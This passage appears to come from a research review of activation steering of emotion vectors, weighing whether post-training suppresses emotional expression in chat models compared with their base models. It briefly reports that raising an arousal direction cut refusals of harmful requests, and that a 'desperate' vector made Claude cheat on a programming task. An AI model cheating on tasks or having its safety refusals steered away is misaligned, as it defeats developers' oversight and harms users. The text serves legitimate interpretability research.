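Ten copies of "contentment" contain nine word pairs, all identical, so they score 1/9, or 0.11, on the repetition test. Most short, normal answers score close to 1. Long texts naturally reuse more pairs, so researchers should cut all answers to the same length before comparing them. Diallo and colleagues instead used entropy, which measures how varied the words are. It is 0 bits for ten copies of one word and 3.3 bits for ten different words. In their steered texts, entropy stayed fairly steady up to a multiplier of 0.15–0.2 for most emotions, then fell along with readers' ratings of comprehensibility.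 For conversations, Herbster and colleagues also count four-word sequences and near-identical sentences repeated from earlier turns.

Word salad is harder to test for because the assistant is normally even-tempered. "I feel heavy today" is coherent, but an unsteered chat model would give it a low probability. If that model scores the text, successful steering may look like breakdown. Scoring with a base model, or with a chat model told to sound sad, reduces the problem.

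Jeong saw Chinese words in the output of both Qwen models at strengths of 0.03 and above. The hostile vector produced a word meaning "invade", and the happy vector produced a phrase meaning "finally arrived". Jeong takes this as a sign that the vectors encode what an emotion is like, not just its name. But strong steering may make Qwen switch to Chinese whatever the vector encodes. Vitenko steered Qwen3 1.7B with a direction unrelated to emotion, and at full strength the model switched to Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard mathematics problems. Testing random vectors of the same length would help to separate the two explanations. Someone who reads Chinese should also check the text, since an answer can change language and remain coherent.

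Emoji are similarly ambiguous. The Gemma 3 chat model produced them when steered toward happy, and its base model did not. An emoji after a cheerful sentence is a normal way to express happiness, so the researcher can delete it and score the remaining text. The chat model wrote the nonword "hostous" when steered away from calm, which is a clearer sign of damage.

A steered model may lose the topic but still write fluent, emotional sentences, as Llama 3.1 did in many of its answers in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. It may also lose track of the dialogue and write the user's next message, or describe the user's feelings as its own. Base models make these dialogue errors without steering, so only an increase over the unsteered rate is evidence that steering caused them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports repeated markers and nearly empty answers from Qwen3.5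 27B under strong steering. Checks for repeated words, Chinese and disclaimers would miss an empty answer, so the minimum length is necessary.

### Breakdown before the intended change

Steered models can start inventing facts before their grammar suffers. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while they summarised chats, news and scientific articles. They multiplied each vector, the difference between two averages, by values from -5 to 5. When the multiplier's size exceeded about 2, the models first made up facts that fitted the steering target, particularly when it was a sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. A sadness vector could similarly lead an assistant to invent a loss, just as the disgust vector led one to claim to have a stomach.

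Unlike the other properties, toxicity hardly appeared until the multiplier passed 2, by which point the text was turning into loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the reason. In the 3B Llama, adding an instruction to be toxic produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown. The model could evidently write such text, but the vector alone was a poor way to obtain it. The researchers did not compare base models, so a weak vector is also a possible explanation.

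Some vectors damage the text without having the intended effect. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, the surprise vector never made readers see more surprise in the text, but it caused one of the steepest declines in text quality.

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes the same problem in larger models. Its author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), while steering them towards "owl" with a vector made from the words "owl" and "hawk". The author also measured how much the vector harmed their answers to five simple programming questions. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl".

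Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their output quality at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. The two results are compatible if larger models also need much stronger steering before they change their answer. Steering is useful only if the answer changes at a lower strength than the one that breaks the text, and a model that tolerates strong steering can still fail to meet that condition. The blog post is a quick test with very simple vectors, though, and its author suspects that overriding a well-known fact is unusually difficult. An assistant's statement about its mood may be easier to change.

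### Models that correct themselves

Near the point of breakdown, some models interrupt their steered text and start again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to explain everyday subjects while using sparse autoencoder features to steer them towards unrelated ones. The autoencoders for the three Gemma chat models had been trained on base models, so in those cases base-derived directions were steering chat models, though not towards emotions.

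When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions, it wrote about standing and sitting, then said "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of its answers, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Restarts were most common slightly below the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100 for relevance. At higher strengths, the text became repetitive and the models failed to recover.

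Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart need not mean that it has detected the steering. When the unsteered model continued the off-topic beginnings of steered answers, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. Something beyond the off-topic text may keep the answer on topic after a restart. Under continued steering, text that followed a real correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length.

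An assistant steered towards sadness might similarly write, "Everything feels heavy. Wait, I'm an AI and don't have moods." This invented answer is coherent and contains both emotional expression and a disclaimer. Scorers should note which came first, because a disclaimer after the emotion could be a correction. No one seems to have measured how often such corrections occur with emotion vectors. They may be rarer than in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, since sadness is at least a relevant answer to "How do you feel?"

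### Finding the working range

The working range starts at the lowest strength that makes coherent emotional answers clearly more common than random vectors do. It ends at the highest strength that keeps the text acceptably coherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently choose strengths by ad hoc tuning, so the researcher should set the criteria for both limits before looking at any steered answers.

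Published studies use two rules to set the upper limit on steering strength. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) require both fluency and prompt adherence to exceed 85%. Herbster and colleagues require the steered model to keep at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved model. This second, relative rule is better for comparing base and chat models. A base model that stays on topic in only 60% of its answers would fail the 85% rule before any steering, but the relative rule would require only 54%.

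The prompts, layer, steered tokens and sampling settings have to stay fixed. The researcher should turn off any repetition penalty, a setting that makes recently used words less likely, because it hides repetition, one of the main signs of breakdown. McKenzie and colleagues used one, so the steering strengths they found usable may not apply without it.

A first sweep can double the strength at each step, from 0.01 to 0.64, with about 50 answers at each. This shows roughly where the answers change and where they break down. A second sweep with more answers covers that region in smaller steps. Suppose it gives these results for a sad vector, with 100 answers per strength:

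| Relative strength | Coherent answers | Coherent answers expressing the assistant's own sadness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 71 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 14 |

Ninety per cent of 98 is about 88, so 0.3 is acceptable and 0.4 is not. If random vectors produce only one or two sad answers, the four at 0.1 could be chance, but the 22 at 0.2 could not. The measured range is therefore 0.2 to 0.3. Tests between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.3 and 0.4 would locate its ends more precisely.

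The last column shows the number of sad answers out of all 100. Dividing by the coherent answers alone would give 46% at 0.3 and 54% at 0.4, making 0.4 look better even though it breaks more than a quarter of the text. The researcher also has to report coherence next to every low emotion rate, because the rate is low at 0.1 when the vector is too weak and again at 0.5 when most of the text is broken.

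Each emotion and each model needs its own sweep of steering strengths. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for all their features instead of adjusting it for each, some features turned the text to gibberish and others had too little effect. Adding and subtracting a vector also need separate sweeps. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that, in two chat models, coherence fell earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one.

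Even a carefully chosen range of steering strengths describes an average over prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that two vectors equally well aligned with a concept can have different effects on the same prompt, and that the effect on an individual prompt is hard to predict. Researchers should therefore confirm the range on new prompts and record how many of them have no usable strength.

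If the range is narrow or empty, a cleaner vector may widen it. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B, a chat model, with its own vectors for seven emotions while it wrote about everyday activities. Under their 85% rule, vectors computed as a plain difference of averages reached an emotion score of 61.9 out of 100. Removing the variation that each emotion shared with other emotions raised the score to 80.1.

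A range measured on single answers may not hold in a long conversation. When the same model was steered towards various topics for 20 turns, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended topic fell from 36% to 10% with the plain vectors, as the text began to repeat itself. With the cleaned vectors, it fell only from 93% to 80%. For an assistant meant for long conversations, the researcher should repeat the coherence tests at later turns and lower the upper limit if the replies fail them.

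## What the needed strength says about suppression

A strength sweep shows how often a model expresses the emotion at each strength. The half-point is the relative strength at which half of the model's answers express the emotion in the assistant's own voice. The strength ratio is the chat model's half-point divided by the base model's. If the same base-derived vector gives a half-point of 0.025 in the base model and 0.075 in the chat model, the ratio is 3.

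If post-training suppressed the emotion, the ratio should be above 1. But the ratio would also be high if the chat model responded weakly to every added vector, or if the vector transferred badly. The half-point is therefore evidence about suppression only once these three causes have been separated.

### From strengths to odds

Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they flatten out near 0 and 100. Log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a share p, do not. They are 0 at 50%, −1 at about 27% and −3 at about 5%. In the simplest model, they rise in a straight line with the strength s:

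log-odds of an expressive answer = a + k × s.

The starting point a is the log-odds without steering, and the slope k is how strongly the model responds to the vector. The half-point, where the log-odds reach 0, is at s = −a/k.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*). They steered it with vectors derived from the model itself for five personas, including a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning, and asked whether it would say various things. At moderate strengths, the log-odds of answering in character rose in proportion to the strength. Their fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results at strengths left out of the fitting. The effect tapered off at higher strengths, and steering had no clear effect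 in another chat model, phi-4-mini.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* shows that, in a simplified mathematical model of next-word prediction, steering with strength s multiplies each word's probability by e^(sM) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. M is high for words that are more common in the texts with the target concept than in the others. Suppose M is 40 for "lonely" and 0 for "fine". A strength of 0.05 then multiplies the odds of "lonely" against "fine" by e² ≈ 7.4, and doubling the strength to 0.1 multiplies them by e⁴ ≈ 55.

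Emotional answers may not follow the line so closely. In Dong and colleagues' results for anger in Llama 2 7B, the average classifier probability was 21%, 46% and 98% at zero, one and two doses. The first dose added 1.1 to the log-odds and the second added 4.1. A straight line through the two outer points would put the half-point at half a dose, but even a full dose did not quite reach it. Although these probabilities are not shares of answers, the same caution applies to shares, so the researcher should test several strengths close to the half-point rather than extrapolate from distant ones.

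### One ratio, different causes

Take a base model with a = −1 and k = 40, so that its half-point is 1/40 = 0.025. Compare it with two invented chat models. The low-start model has a = −3 and k = 40, and the weak-response model has a = −1 and k = 13.3. Both have a half-point of 0.075 and a strength ratio of 3, but their answers differ at almost every other strength:

| Relative strength | Base model | Low-start chat model | Weak-response chat model |
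|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 12% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% | 42% |
| 0.075 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 73% | 58% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 95% | 73% |

Without steering, the weak-response model is as expressive as its base on these prompts, whereas post-training has made the low-start model much less expressive. The low-start model's slope matches the base model's, with its rate climbing from 27% to 73% as the strength rises by 0.05. The weak-response model needs an increase of 0.15 for the same climb.

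Using targets other than half offers another check. To reach 30%, the base model needs a strength of 0.004, the low-start model 0.054 and the weak-response model 0.011. To reach 70%, they need 0.046, 0.096 and 0.139. The low-start model always needs 0.05 more than the base model, so its ratio to the base model falls from 14 at the lower target to 2 at the higher one. The weak-response model always needs three times as much as the base model. A constant difference from the base model therefore points to a lower starting point, and a constant ratio to a weaker response.

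When the chat model has a lower starting point, the extra strength is also more useful to report than the ratio, because it is the amount of steering that brings the chat model back to the base model's unsteered rate, in this case 27%. The ratio can be misleading when both models rarely express the emotion. Suppose the base model expresses it in 5.5% of answers and the chat model in 1%, and both have a slope of 40. Post-training has cut the odds almost sixfold, but the half-points are 0.071 and 0.115, a ratio of only 1.6. If the base model expresses the emotion in more than half of its answers without steering, its half-point is negative and the ratio is meaningless.

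A weak response to steering can still matter in ordinary use. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples in the prompt and steering add up in log-odds, so an emotional conversation may act much like steering with the vector. If a distressing conversation has the same effect as steering at a strength of 0.05, the base model is expressive in 73% of its answers and the weak-response model in only 42%. Direct questions about feelings would not detect this reduction, but the situations that provoke emotion in the baseline procedure should.

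A poorly matched vector produces the same curve as a weak response. If the base-derived vector has a cosine of 1/3 to the chat model's own sadness direction, and the model responds only to that direction, the slope falls from 40 to 13.3. The reasoning vectors that Sinii and colleagues moved between models lost part of their benefit through this kind of mismatch. Steering with the chat-derived vector distinguishes the two explanations. A half-point of 0.025 with that vector would mean that the chat model responds normally and the base-derived vector was poorly matched. If the half-point stays at 0.075, the chat model itself responds weakly.

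Averaging over prompts can also distort the slope. Suppose post-training lowers the starting point from −1 to −5 on half of the prompts, perhaps those that mention AI, but not on the rest. The slope is 40 for every prompt. At a strength of 0.075, 88% of answers to the unaffected prompts and 12% of answers to the affected ones are expressive, for an average of 50%. Without steering, the average is 14%. A researcher who fits a line to these two averages would get a starting point of −1.8 and a slope of 24, and would wrongly conclude that the model responds more weakly to steering. Fitting a separate starting point for each prompt avoids this mistake.

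### Reading the possible outcomes

The half-point is only one of several results a sweep can give, since the chat model may never reach it. The table gives the main outcomes for a base-derived vector that works in the base model:

| Outcome in the chat model | Reading it supports | Other explanations | Deciding control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same half-point as the base model | No suppression | A lower start hidden by a stronger response; sympathy scored as the assistant's emotion | Unsteered rates; scores for whose emotion it is |
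| Higher half-point | The direction survives and expression is suppressed | Weak response to all vectors; poorly matched vector | Slope; unrelated vector; chat-derived vector |
| Disclaimers at every strength | A separate habit of disclaiming | Inactive vector; self-correction | Stories about others; disclaimer direction subtracted as well |
| Breakdown before the half-point | The representation has changed | Poor vector; fragile model; very strong suppression | Chat-derived or trained vector; breakdown point of the base model |

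Finding the same half-point in the base and chat models looks like the clearest evidence against suppression, but the unsteered rates can overturn it. A chat model with a = −3 and k = 120 also has a half-point of 0.025, although only 5% of its unsteered answers are expressive. That would take a threefold increase in response to steering, which is unlikely. A smaller increase is plausible, given that the largest of Jeong's sensitivity ratios was 1.33. If a difference of that size carried over to the answers, it could hide a fall in the unsteered rate from 27% to 21%.

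A higher half-point may mean that the chat model is harder to steer in general, even after the chat-derived vector has ruled out a bad match. The control is a vector for something that post-training had little reason to discourage, such as the weather. If the chat model also needs three times the base model's strength to talk about rain, the ratio of 3 for sadness isn't evidence that post-training suppressed sadness in particular.

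This kind of general resistance could come from post-training. McKenzie and colleagues strengthened self-correction under steering by training a model on invented examples of models correcting themselves. Developers who train an assistant to notice its mistakes might therefore raise its half-point for every emotion without trying to suppress any of them. Counting restarts, and separately scoring the text before each one, would show how much of the extra strength is needed to overcome self-correction.

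If 60% of the chat model's answers contain only a disclaimer at every steering strength, at most 40% can express emotion, so the model has no half-point (the strength at which half of all answers are expressive). But among the remaining answers, half may be expressive at a strength of 0.025, as in the base model. That pattern would suggest that the emotion vector works normally and that something else triggers the disclaimers.

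The calculation is only suggestive, because the prompts that don't trigger a disclaimer may also be the ones that most easily bring out emotion. A cleaner test would subtract the disclaimer direction while adding the emotion vector, with a control run that only subtracts the disclaimer direction. If sadness appears in the combined run at about the steering strength the base model needed, and doesn't appear in the control, the disclaimer was blocking it. If the combined run yields only polite, even-tempered answers, the next step is to check whether the vector still makes stories sad.

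If the chat model's text breaks down before half of its answers are expressive, the sweep gives only a lower bound on the ratio of the two models' half-points, the strengths at which half of the answers are expressive. Suppose the base model's half-point is 0.025 and the chat model is still below half at 0.3, the highest strength it can take before its text breaks down. The ratio is then above 12, but it may be 13, or the chat model may not reach half at any strength. This is weak evidence that the representation has changed, since a badly estimated vector would give the same result.

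*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows how badly an estimated vector can underperform. It compares vectors extracted from activations without training with vectors trained to produce a behaviour, over nine behaviours and 18 models. The trained vectors scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted ones 0.17, even though selecting the best extracted vector favoured extraction. Extracted vectors did about as well as trained ones at making models write bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). They achieved nothing at making models act as a "grumpy critic", speak like a pirate or answer in French, where trained vectors scored between 0.19 and 0.43.

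A sadness vector may fail more because of how it was extracted than because of post-training. To test this, a researcher could train a vector on expressive answers in the chat model and see whether it works at a strength that keeps the text coherent. Training can also add behavior the model never had, so the researcher would need to train a vector on the same answers in the base model for comparison.

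### Three views of what post-training does

Dong and colleagues argue that alignment suppressed an ability that language models already had. They say developers restrain a model's "self-cognition" to prevent harmful output, and that this also suppresses emotional expression. The obvious weakness of this argument is that they didn't compare chat models with base models. Their best reply is that their vectors came from the difference between a chat model's neutral answers and its answers when told to be emotional, so the chat model had the ability and a plain instruction could bring it out.

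That reply shows that the model can act angry, but not where the ability came from. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, which may partly explain why the model can act angry on request. An ability can also go unused without being suppressed. A person who can shout but speaks quietly in a library is following a convention, and an assistant's even temper could be similar. Comparing the assistant with its base model would show whether the even temper appeared only after post-training.

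Jeong thinks post-training changes the surface of behaviour, which he calls the "Shell", but not the representations in the "Core". He bases this partly on a comparison of two ways of making emotion vectors. The average similarity between a model's emotion vectors varied little across models when they read prewritten passages, but much more when they wrote their own stories. Jeong concludes that post-training affects how much a model uses its emotion representations while writing, but hardly affects how it represents emotion while reading.

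Rotating all the vectors together would not change these scores, but the similar best layers in five of his six pairs of base and chat models also support his view. The steering experiment can test his view that only the surface has changed. If he is right, base-derived and chat-derived vectors should have similar half-points in the chat model. Stories about sad people should also require no more steering strength in the chat model than in the base model, unless the surface change affects all writing.

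According to Sofroniew and colleagues, post-training changes which emotions are active, but the representations are largely inherited from pretraining. Their measurements allow a rough prediction of the steering strength needed to reverse this change. Adding a vector at a small relative strength s raises the state's cosine similarity to that vector by about s, if the state has average length. Post-training lowered Claude's average similarity to the "exuberant" vector by 0.028, so steering at a strength of about 0.028 should restore the base model's level. With a slope of 40, a drop of that size would lower the starting point by 1.1 and cut exuberant answers from 27% to 11%.

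The same calculation gives the opposite result for "brooding", which rose by 0.040. On this view, the chat model should need less strength than its base model to sound brooding and more to sound exuberant. A general block on emotional expression would instead raise the half-point for every emotion. A sweep over a few lively and a few quiet emotions could therefore distinguish a shift from a block, if the base model expresses them all to some extent.

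The weak point in this account is still the assumption that chat-derived vectors keep their meaning in the base model. The team's best evidence for that assumption is the experiment that steered the base model's preferences. The base model's preferences were weaker than the chat model's, with the scores for the two options closer together, but the ranking was similar except for the unsafe and misaligned activities. Post-training may therefore have made Claude act more decisively on emotional representations it already had, which is hard to call suppression.

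The three views conflict less than they appear to. Post-training could leave the directions in place, as Jeong thinks, while lowering the starting score of lively emotions, as in Claude, and adding a disclaimer that hides what remains. Each change would raise the half-point for exuberance in a different way, and the researcher can measure the changes separately.

### Whether steering releases emotion or creates it

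All three views treat the emotion vector as acting on something like an emotional state. A simpler possibility is that it makes emotional words more likely. A strong enough push towards words like "heavy" and "lonely" would produce sad answers in almost any model, whether or not post-training had suppressed anything.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) develop this idea as "lexical mediation". They made emotion vectors from Reddit comments and combined them into one direction for valence and one for arousal. They steered three chat models, each with its own directions, and found that raising arousal made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. They argue that this happens because refusals depend on a few typical words. In Llama 3.1 8B, 77% of refusals contained "I can't", and none of the helpful answers did. These words lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal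 end of the model's emotional space, so raising arousal makes them less likely.

The table shows the effect on harmful requests in Llama. The log-odds compare typical refusal words with typical words of compliance at the start of the answer:

| Strength along arousal | Change in log-odds of refusal words | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | +1.89 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 86.5% |
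| +0.10 | −2.18 | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | −5.63 | 59.5% |

The log-odds change by 17 to 22 per unit of strength at every point, so the relationship is nearly linear. The refusal rate changes far less than expected from the change in word odds. A log-odds drop of 5.63 applied equally to every prompt would take the rate from 86.5% to about 2%. Many requests probably start with such high odds of refusal that refusal remains more likely even after a large drop. This is another reason to fit each prompt separately.

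To test whether the words cause the behaviour, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 typical words, saving them at the start of the answer and reusing them at every later step. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing, so the typical words clearly matter for refusing. The evidence that steering works through them is less convincing. Lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points normally and by 18 points with the scores frozen, from 26% to 44%. If steering worked only through these words, freezing their scores should have removed its effect. However, the saved scores may have included the first effect of steering, so the test is inconclusive. Sun and colleagues say that other mechanisms may be at work.

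The word account offers a mundane explanation for some of the most striking results about the assistant's feelings. If an emotion vector makes a stock opening such as "As an AI" less likely, the disclaimer disappears and an emotional sentence can take its place, even if no emotion was being suppressed. Hollowell's finding that the token embeddings of base Gemma already contain much of the arrangement of emotions also suggests that vocabulary could explain much of the effect.

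*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* reports that when chat models were steered with their own vectors, emotional intensity kept rising with strength, while the meaning of the text drifted away from the original. With moderate steering, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model came close to the emotional intensity of an unsteered 70-billion-parameter one. These results don't identify the level at which steering has restored a suppressed emotion and begins to manufacture one. Identifying that level requires the base model's unsteered rate.

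Three results are good evidence against the word account. In Sofroniew and colleagues' test of preferences, Claude answered with A or B, neither of which is an emotional word, yet adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity made Claude choose that activity more often. Steering with "desperate" also made Claude cheat on a programming task without any visible emotion in its text. The activation of Hollowell's base Gemma vectors peaked on the word for their emotion only 6.1% of the time in documents that contained it. This last result is about what the vectors detect, not what they do when added, but a vector that only detected the word would have peaked there more often.

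These replies show that emotion vectors can do more than promote emotional words, but they don't show that the vector did more in a particular sad answer. A variant of the freezing test would help. The researcher adds the sad vector while holding the scores of a few hundred sad words at their unsteered values. If the assistant still expresses sadness through ordinary words ("I keep coming back to that conversation, and I wish it had gone on"), the vector has changed more than vocabulary. As a further check, Hollowell's embedding-only vectors should have a much higher half-point than the vectors from layer 31, or no half-point at all.

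The strength ratio would still be useful if post-training had only made sad words rarer in the assistant's answers. The chat model would then start from a lower rate of sad words and need more steering strength than the base model. Post-training would still have reduced emotional expression, which is all that suppression means here. But it would be wrong to think that the chat model had an intact sadness that was blocked until the vector released it.

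### Whether post-training is a removable offset

In the low-start model, post-training has the same effect as adding a constant amount of the opposite emotion, and a dose of 0.05 cancels it. If post-training as a whole mostly adds a fixed offset to the base model's activations, then adding that offset to the base model should produce an assistant, and subtracting it from the chat model should restore the base model's behaviour.

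The blog post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* tests the first half of this prediction. The experiment kept the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base frozen and trained vectors to add at each of the model's 36 layers, one or three per layer. Training adjusted the vectors until the model predicted example conversations well. The eleven runs used between 100 and 20,000 conversations, and two of them produced gibberish.

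With the better vectors, the base model followed instructions, took turns and referred to itself as an AI assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results on 25 tasks, and the best came close to Qwen's own chat model. The model's main weakness was ending its turn. With one of the best sets, trained on 1,250 conversations and scaled to 1.5 times its trained size, the model kept up six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages as well. At three times the trained size, it tended to answer in Spanish. Above about four times, it ended its answer immediately.

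The author takes this as evidence that base models already contain what an assistant needs and that post-training may mostly select and reinforce existing patterns. That is a fair reading, given that the vectors added only 92,000 to 276,000 numbers to a model with four billion parameters. But a vector can imitate post-training without working the same way. In most runs, the lengths of the trained vectors started at around 0.5 and decreased through the layers, while the activations of both the base and chat models had magnitudes of 400 to 1,000 after the first five layers. The author suspects that the vectors and post-training work by very different mechanisms. The evaluation was also small, and the author's impression of the runs didn't always match the grades.

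*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how readily Llama 3.1 8B gives in to a cue in the prompt, which the paper calls "caving". It derives a vector from post-training by subtracting the base model's average state from that of a version trained on example answers, with both recorded at a single layer on prompts without a cue. Adding this vector to the base model raised the rate of caving from 0.18 to 0.87 at layer 12 and 0.88 at layer 14. A random vector of about the same length had no effect. Doubling or tripling the post-training vector never raised the rate further, and tripling it made the model less accurate.

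This is better evidence of an offset than the assistant vectors provide, because nobody trained the vector to produce the behaviour. But a large part of the offset, which looks like an effect of post-training, may come from how the base model represents a speaker's behaviour in a dialogue. The researchers made a second vector by putting eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the base model's prompt and recording how its state changed. This vector, which involves no post-training, raised caving to 0.53 and 0.62, more than half of the full effect.

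Neither experiment measured emotional expression, and neither subtracted its vectors from the chat model to see whether the base model's behaviour returned. The assistant-vector post reports one test with a negative multiplier, but that test used the base model. The text remained conversational, and the model became much worse at ending its turns. Caving and turn-taking are also simpler than talking about one's feelings, where chat tuning may have changed the assistant's identity, disclaimers and emotional tone separately.

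The readings from Claude only partly fit a constant offset. The shift was similar on neutral and challenging prompts, as expected from such an offset, but it was larger on the challenging ones and in the later layers. A fixed vector added at one layer can't explain why the size of the shift depends on the prompt, unless later layers amplify it more on some prompts than on others.

A direct test would run the base and chat models from the main experiment on neutral questions in the same format, then subtract the base model's average state just before the answer from the chat model's. Adding this offset to the base model should lower its rate of emotional answers to the chat model's rate, and subtracting it from the chat model should raise that model's rate. Repeating the test with an offset made only from extra dialogue would show how much of the change comes from the dialogue setting.

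Suppose the base model expresses sadness in 27% of its answers and the chat model in 5%. If subtracting the offset brings the chat model back to about 27% and its answers remain coherent, the suppression can be removed without an emotion vector. If the answers become emotional but also claim human experiences, such as a childhood or a bad back, the subtraction has removed the assistant persona. If the rate stays at 5% after the subtraction, but the base-derived sad vector raises it to 27% at a strength of 0.05, the vector compensates for post-training's effect on sadness without reversing it.
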